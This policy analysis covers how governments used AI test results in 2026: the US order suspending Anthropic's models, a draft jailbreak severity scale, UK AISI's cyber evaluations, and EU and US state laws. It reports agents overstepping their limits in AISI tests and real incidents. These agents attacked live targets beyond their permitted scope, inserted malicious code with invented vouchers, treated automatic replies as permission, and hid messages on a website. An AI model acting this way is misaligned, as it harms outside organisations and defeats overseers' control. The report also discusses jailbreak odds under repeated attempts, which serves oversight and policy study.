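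A 99% block rate also gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and repeated ones may attract attention. Anthropic also says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

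The order gives developers a strong incentive to block too much, because a jailbreak can cost them weeks of sales, while programmers who get worse answers to harmless questions are unlikely to complain to the government. The people affected include defenders trying to repair their own software.

### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After the settlement, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

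| What is scored | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

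Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell then would have counted as severe, but the same output today would score CJS-0 because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

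On Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's finding would score at or near CJS-0, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring. The choice of baseline is also a problem. As public models improve, a given jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do, so its score falls even though attackers have become more dangerous.

CNAS had proposed similar criteria on 26 June, adding whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or through a long autonomous task. More importantly, it wants CAISI and the NSA to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and rate them. This step was missing on 12 June. Neither proposal specifies the score at which a government should take a model off the market.

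### The request to OpenAI

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, citing the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI released it to a short list on 26 June and delayed the full public launch. Gold reports that the company objected, saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

Nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 or a failed test. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. The official did not say which test would show that a model had reached that level. METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the answer could easily depend on the choice of test and scoring rule.

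This was formally only a request, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce force a competitor to withdraw two products in one evening. In the same Axios report, a person familiar with the Fable order called it "a de-facto licensing regime."

### Acting before checking

A quick suspension can be reasonable even when the evidence is poor. If a jailbreak might let criminals attack banks or hospitals, a pause of a few days does little harm by comparison, and the government can reverse it. The minister in the worked example would delay a model at a 20% chance of danger, which is well short of proof.

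This argument justifies a pause only for as long as it takes to check the finding. Fable 5 was offline for almost 19 days. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and Nolan reports that a British member of parliament described hospitals, companies and researchers that had been using it. Security teams lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. An independent check in the first few days might have prevented much of this disruption or shown that the government was right.

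The legal tool was also a poor fit for the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The four members of Congress understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, issued under a rule about foreign military intelligence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Congress and regulators never designed these powers for publicly available AI systems. He thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

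Restricting access by nationality would not have fixed the jailbreak. Even if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could still have exploited the weakness in Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released to a small group of partners without most of the cyber safeguards, so the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards did not change the risk from Mythos 5.

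Concern about foreign access better explains why Mythos was included. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had widened access to an earlier version of Mythos, and the company's new partners included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Kingdon's theory fits this sequence well, because some officials had a remedy ready when Amazon presented an urgent problem.

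Others suspected the administration held a grudge against Anthropic, which it had labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, and the request to OpenAI suggests officials were worried about more than one company, though only Anthropic received a compulsory order. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. If the government had published a threshold before 9 June, he could have checked whether Fable 5 had crossed it.

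## What the UK government did with its AI Security Institute's findings

The US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market without publishing a test of it. In Britain, by contrast, AISI publishes detailed results, but ministers have no legal power to hold back a model because of them. AISI's findings therefore matter only if someone acts on them, such as the developer, a company with a network to defend, or a prime minister who can change the law.

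### An institute without a veto

The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, and not on bias or free speech. In June 2026 the institute still listed research on how AI systems influence people's views, so its remit remained broader than the new name suggests.

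AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the government's research computers. It is part of a ministry and has no statute of its own, so it has less formal independence than NICE or the GAO. In December 2026 its web pages still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the government had moved ministerial posts by then. The chair of the House of Commons science committee addressed a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

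AISI's position inside government helps at step 3. As of June 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gave the institute more direct access to the head of government than most evaluators have.

AISI's weak point is its access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, and argues that this arrangement has been under threat. AISI therefore has to criticise companies while staying on good terms with them.

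The US government may have some say too. Its June order on Mythos 5, read literally, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving the model to AISI's British staff. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that AISI was testing the newest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The relationship has also helped the public see American results. In late July, while the US centre CAISI's own reports were reportedly halted, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so at least one of CAISI's results became public.

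### Three takeovers in ten attempts

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first looking round the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

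AISI then received a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no earlier model had solved.

Ten attempts is a very small sample. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the count. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

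| Model | Complete takeovers | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

A minister could safely conclude that the model can sometimes do this, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Even if the success rate were 7%, the bottom of the April interval, an attacker would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

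She could not conclude that the later version was twice as good. If both versions had the same underlying rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would still occur in about 26% of comparisons. The completed attacks also don't prove that Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6, because the two intervals overlap. The step counts are better evidence that it did, because every attempt contributes to them.

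The intervals also account only for chance, not for the ways the test was easier than a real attack. The simulated network had no staff defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. If a minister had told Parliament that the model could bring down a major bank, the test would not have supported the claim.

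### Advice as the first response

AISI ended its April post by advising organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems properly and keep logs. It also pointed them to a certification scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the public and business. The advice suited the finding, because the simulated network lacked several ordinary defences. It was voluntary and did not restrict the model.

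In its May post, AISI said that it measures how fast AI hacking skills improve to help governments prepare, while bodies such as the NCSC publish advice for businesses. AISI mentioned that the NCSC had recently issued advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities, but did not claim that the Mythos result prompted this advice.

AISI tracks improvement with a time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by nearly 3 and the second by nearly 6, so a firm that reviews its defences annually would face a much larger increase between reviews at the second rate. The estimate is rough because only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and human experts had timed few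 of those.

Another AISI result strengthens the case for starting with defence. In July, AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap held, models as capable as April's Mythos Preview would be available to download between about August and November. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a British power to delay Mythos Preview would have postponed access to similar capabilities by months at most.

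### Agents that attacked real targets

AISI's next important finding came from a hacking exercise that went wrong. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

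The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) is not a useful estimate of how often agents misbehave. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. AISI had also allowed internet access, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and, in some runs, worded the task so that it seemed impossible within the rules. Ordinary users don't get a model set up this way. Even so, some agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

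*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported the disclosure on 6 August, nine days after the discovery. That was a quick disclosure for a finding that embarrassed the evaluator. AISI promised live monitoring of its tests and tighter limits on internet access, and said it intended to have METR review the incident.

In September AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before public release. This time, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing could reach a real target. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol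 and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope software after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. It often asked permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

The main weakness, which AISI acknowledged, is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also meant to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of what a customer would see.

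AISI published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have seen them earlier and acted on them, but the public could not have used them to argue about the release before it began.

### The response in the autumn

Parliament reacted to the summer's incidents before the government did. In her letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. Her questions concerned the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July, and she did not mention the incident at AISI.

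On 12 October the Cabinet Office, AISI and the NCSC announced that the government would extend two pilots in which AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The government would also consider how operators should report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the NCSC would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

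The last of these measures closely matches what AISI had found in August and September. But the announcement does not link it to any AISI result, and officials had other reasons to act, including the attack on Hugging Face and an OpenAI agent's break-in at a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare. AISI's findings probably contributed, but nobody outside government can say how much.

The clearest use of AISI's findings at the top of government came on 30 November, when Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter that AISI's directors had written to him the day before, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. Its main conclusion, quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham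 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, was that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it. The directors added that they remained "highly uncertain".

Burnham read out that caveat, but some of the coverage left it out. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gives the conclusion without the uncertainty and says his comments rested on AISI's research into the doubling of hacking tasks. That research measures hacking and does not directly test whether AI systems can build better AI systems without people, the danger Burnham stressed.

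According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. AISI would publish proposed international standards and offer its testing to other countries. The statement also mentions £500 million from the Budget for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not give a separate figure for testing.

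A day later AISI published a new result, and this time the NCSC explicitly acted on it. AISI had consulted the NCSC in building harder simulations, including one called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the test to last for months.

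Peter Haigh of the NCSC used the result to urge organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours and take obsolete systems offline. He also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He acknowledged that none of the advice was new, but the NCSC was giving it more urgently because of AISI's result.

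The actions with a stated link to AISI are a minority of what officials did in 2026:

| When | Action | Stated link to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| By May | NCSC advice on using AI to find vulnerabilities | AISI mentions the advice but claims no credit |
| 12 October | Larger cyber-defence pilots; planning for agent incidents | AISI takes part; no test result cited |
| November | NCSC warning of an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years | None reported |
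| Late November | Bank of England warning about frontier models | None reported |
| 30 November | Cabinet committee and G20 plan | Prime minister cites AISI's letter |
| 30 November | Review of every department's cyber defences | None; prompted by an attack on the benefits ministry |
| Early December | NCSC call to strengthen defences | Cites AISI's tests of the Astra models |

Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports the two November warnings. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for more international cooperation on testing new models, which supports the kind of work AISI does, though he did not cite the institute.

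Even in the best case, the attack on the benefits ministry makes it harder to credit AISI's findings alone for the government's response. The attack forced services offline only days before Burnham spoke, and he said that AI tools had enabled it. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough says that it took both the attack and AISI's letter to get him "truly exercised" about AI. The same article cites the Financial Times's view that AI had seemed largely peripheral for Burnham when he took office. This sequence fits Kingdon's theory. AISI had been publishing evidence since the spring, and a visible failure gave the prime minister a reason to act on it. TRT Haber reports that he had also seen the Zero Energy results before his statement, so the letter, the test results and the attack all reached him within a few days.

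### The bill that did not arrive

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek suitable legislation. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had planned a short bill requiring companies to hand over their models for AISI to test. Ministers then delayed it because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By then the government was talking about introducing a broader bill later.

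The official case against early legislation was more general. In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (December 2025), the UK government preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI in each setting instead of adopting "rigid, one‑size‑fits‑all rules". Narayan (2026), in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's job as understanding risks and helping companies manage them.

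These reasons have some merit. Most leading developers are American, and a British law that annoyed them might lead them to withdraw the access they now give AISI voluntarily. Rules written around one year's tests would also become outdated quickly, as Zero Energy did. But the argument for aligning with the United States became much weaker in June 2026, when the US government forced two models off the market. After that, alignment no longer clearly meant leaving developers alone.

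Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Commons business committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps the committee found, including no legal right of access to models, no agreed risk thresholds, and no power to stop an unsafe release. The committee wants ministers to use AISI's evidence to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a separate regulator to enforce the decision.

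Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November, Burnham committed to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but his statement contained no frontier AI bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security duties for essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, and extends them to data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government was considering whether to use the bill for some AI risks, including systems that escape human control, but as described, its duties fall mainly on the organisations that a model might be used to attack.

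### Fixes, warnings and release decisions

Ministers tend to present AISI as a body that gets results by helping developers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes Narayan on finding vulnerabilities in models and fixing them before wide use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who call AISI highly effective, say its pre-deployment tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. This could well be AISI's most valuable work, but it is also the hardest to check. The count of vulnerabilities has the same defect as the count of families turned around. It doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were, how many the developers fixed or how many the developers would have found themselves.

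The findings' effect on what officials understand and whom they warn is better documented. The NCSC issued advice based on a test result almost immediately, probably because it gives advice routinely. Similarly, American cities adopted new wording far more often when they were already sending the letter. Burnham's statement is an example of what Weiss called gradual influence on how officials see a problem, although his view changed only after four months and a cyberattack.

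A British minister cannot delay the release of a dangerous model, as the minister in the worked example could. Even a perfect AISI test would not help him prevent the release unless he could persuade the developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June even though AISI had made early progress against its safeguards, and no minister was required to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

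This doesn't show that ministers would have stopped any of these models if they had the power. Astra's results came from tests with safeguards off. To decide on its release, a minister would also have needed results with safeguards on and a threshold to compare them with, and Britain has not published a threshold. Without one, a minister with the legal power to act would have been in roughly the same position as Lutnick on 12 June.

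For now the decision stays with the companies. Narayan told them in October that they should not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on the day of Burnham's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer. Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier and pressed him on the pace of progress, but had no power to order or extend the delay.

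## Laws that attach duties to AI test results

The European Commission has legal powers over AI models that British ministers lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its model and order the model off the European market. California and New York have also passed laws on the most advanced models.

The AI laws often require developers to test their models and report the results, and often give a public body the power to act on those results. They almost never require that body to act, whereas the NICE regulations require the health service to pay for a recommended drug.

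### From an alert to a fine

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

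If researchers found that a model on sale in Europe could take over a well-defended company network, the finding could reach the AI Office through the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to.

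The European Commission would probably ask for documents first. *Article 91* lets it request the developer's test records and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer "shall supply" the information.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92*, in RGPD's copy of the legal text, says the office "may" do so after consulting the board of member states. The office may also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel.

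Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, the Commission can demand access to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), as well as any access the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. METR had no such powers when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or its rivals in at least the previous 12 months.

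After a bad result, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may instead accept the developer's promises and make them binding. In an emergency, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model from reaching the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs *prima facie* evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so interim measures would be harder to justify against a developer that followed every procedure and still produced a dangerous model.

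Fines under Article 101 also depend on a breach, such as refusing access, giving misleading answers or ignoring a required measure, and a bad test score is not a breach. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, and Claude Fable 5 was off the market for almost 19 days in June. A company that earned most of its money from one model could therefore lose more from a short ban than from the largest fine.

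| Stage | What the Commission may choose to do | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Use its powers, or not | Tell the board of member states about any measures it takes |
| Request for information (91) | Send one | State the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
| Evaluation (92) | Test the model or appoint experts | Consult the board first; give reasons when it demands access |
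| Measures (93) | Require fixes, restrict or withdraw the model, accept promises | Respect the developer's right to be heard |
| Fine (101) | Impose one | Send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply |

Everything in the right-hand column is procedural. The Act never requires the Commission to restrict a model once a test reaches a certain score, and these articles don't require it to publish an evaluation or explain a decision to do nothing. The minister in the worked example, who released the model whatever the test showed, could do the same under this law, but she could no longer claim that she had no power to stop it.

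This discretion makes sense because a fixed score written into law in 2024 would be badly out of date by now, and a score can depend heavily on the counting rule, as METR's did. But a law could require reasons without setting a fixed score.

### What developers must test and report

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that spells out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

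The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The developer writes a framework for assessing four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must define in advance how much risk it will accept, and should release the model only if it judges the risk to be within that limit. Before release, it tests the model and sends the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for releasing the model.

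This is a decision threshold agreed in advance, but the developer chooses it. A company in a hurry can set a lenient one, and the AI Office then has to argue that it is unreasonable. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

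Outside evaluators are the code's main check on this. A developer must normally use them, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. In July the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a draft scoring system for deciding who is qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. This standard is sensible, but many evaluators depend on developers for access or money. If few of them pass, more developers could truthfully report that they found no one qualified.

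The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how much discretion companies still have over what they report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company formally reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as a message board, and it filed no formal report on an incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers disclosed the RubyGems incident in September and claimed that OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim.

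Euractiv says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to count, so OpenAI may not have broken any rule. But the company is the first to decide whether an event counts, and the AI Office can't easily question that decision if it doesn't know about the event.

### The powers in use

The Commission used its powers within a month of their taking effect on 2 August. In the days before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their agents' break-ins at other organisations, and an official said it might follow up "more formally" (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be wrong, because *AI companies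 get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that about 10 of the requests concerned safety and about 20 concerned copyright and training data. The safety requests asked how developers protect their models and monitor their use. They also asked what access outside evaluators get and what the developer did about their recommendations, according to the compliance firm Nemko Digital. To answer the last question, a company must account for what it did with a finding, but nobody has a right to ask the Commission the same thing.

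The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes it slightly unclear how binding they were. According to Mondaq, the Act's separate rules for AI systems let a company ignore a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and says the developer "shall" answer, so under that wording the requests were binding.

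In October the Commission began looking into the break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the replies arrived on 24 November.

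In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had sent several requests, the lightest of those powers, but had announced no model evaluation, restriction or fine.

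The Commission did not have the full replies until more than four months after the Hugging Face attack in mid-July. The Trump administration forced Fable 5 off the market in about a day. The European procedure is much fairer to the developer, but it leaves a possibly dangerous model on sale while it runs, unless the Commission uses its interim powers.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

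The Commission may also lack jurisdiction over these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents broke out during tests, and some lawyers told the press that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents.

The better argument against applying the exemption is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A weaker argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which an attack on a real company looks like. That phrase was written for planned trials, and these attacks were unplanned. The exemption would also be hard to invoke for any model that was already on sale when the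 test took place.

If the companies win this argument, the law will apply least before a model's release, when safety tests are most useful. Test findings from that stage could still change the report that the developer must send to the AI Office, but the developer could decide for itself how to handle an accident during testing.

### How the high-risk rules slipped

The AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or sets insurance prices. Developers must test these against metrics and thresholds they define beforehand. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

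In July 2025, more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the EU's AI Act. The Commission's spokesman replied, "There is no pause," according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). In November, the Commission proposed a pause as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
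|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* describes growing pressure from business and lobby groups, and a wish to keep Europe competitive, especially with the United States. A stronger argument for delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Small firms would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the standards would require, and they could less easily afford a wrong guess than large American companies.

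Opponents, including many civil rights groups, replied that late standards justify a delay until the standards exist, and that people refused a job or a loan by a faulty system would go unprotected in the meantime. The high-risk rules mostly don't apply to systems that were on the market before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly, so a later deadline permanently exempts more systems. Companies that had spent money to be ready on time also learned that they can benefit from waiting and lobbying instead.

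The postponement did not apply to the rules on general-purpose models, so the AI Office could still send its requests in August. The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Political pressure therefore weakened the Act unevenly, delaying the part that would have cost the largest number of European businesses money.

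The pressure on the remaining part comes mostly from abroad. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions. The Commission also wants Washington's help. After the US midterms it renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. It therefore has to decide whether to prosecute two leading American companies while asking their government for help. There is no public evidence that this has slowed the case, although a slow case would be consistent with it.

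### California and New York

Federal review of new AI models in the United States is voluntary, so compulsory duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, which mainly requires disclosure.

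| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, normally with outside evaluators; the AI Office if it chooses | The developer, which must disclose any use of outside evaluators | The developer |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office; the public at most gets a summary | The public gets a summary; the state's emergency office gets summaries of risks from internal use | The public gets a summary; a state office receives incident reports |
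| Deadline for serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What a bad result can lead to | Required fixes, a market ban, or a fine if the developer broke the rules | No power to stop a release; up to $1 million per violation | No power to stop a release; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

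California's law gives a bad test result some legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework listing the capabilities it considers dangerous and how it will respond to them, and the attorney general can sue if the developer ignores it. A result that crosses the developer's own threshold can therefore create a duty to respond. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is also very little to a company with revenue in the billions. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

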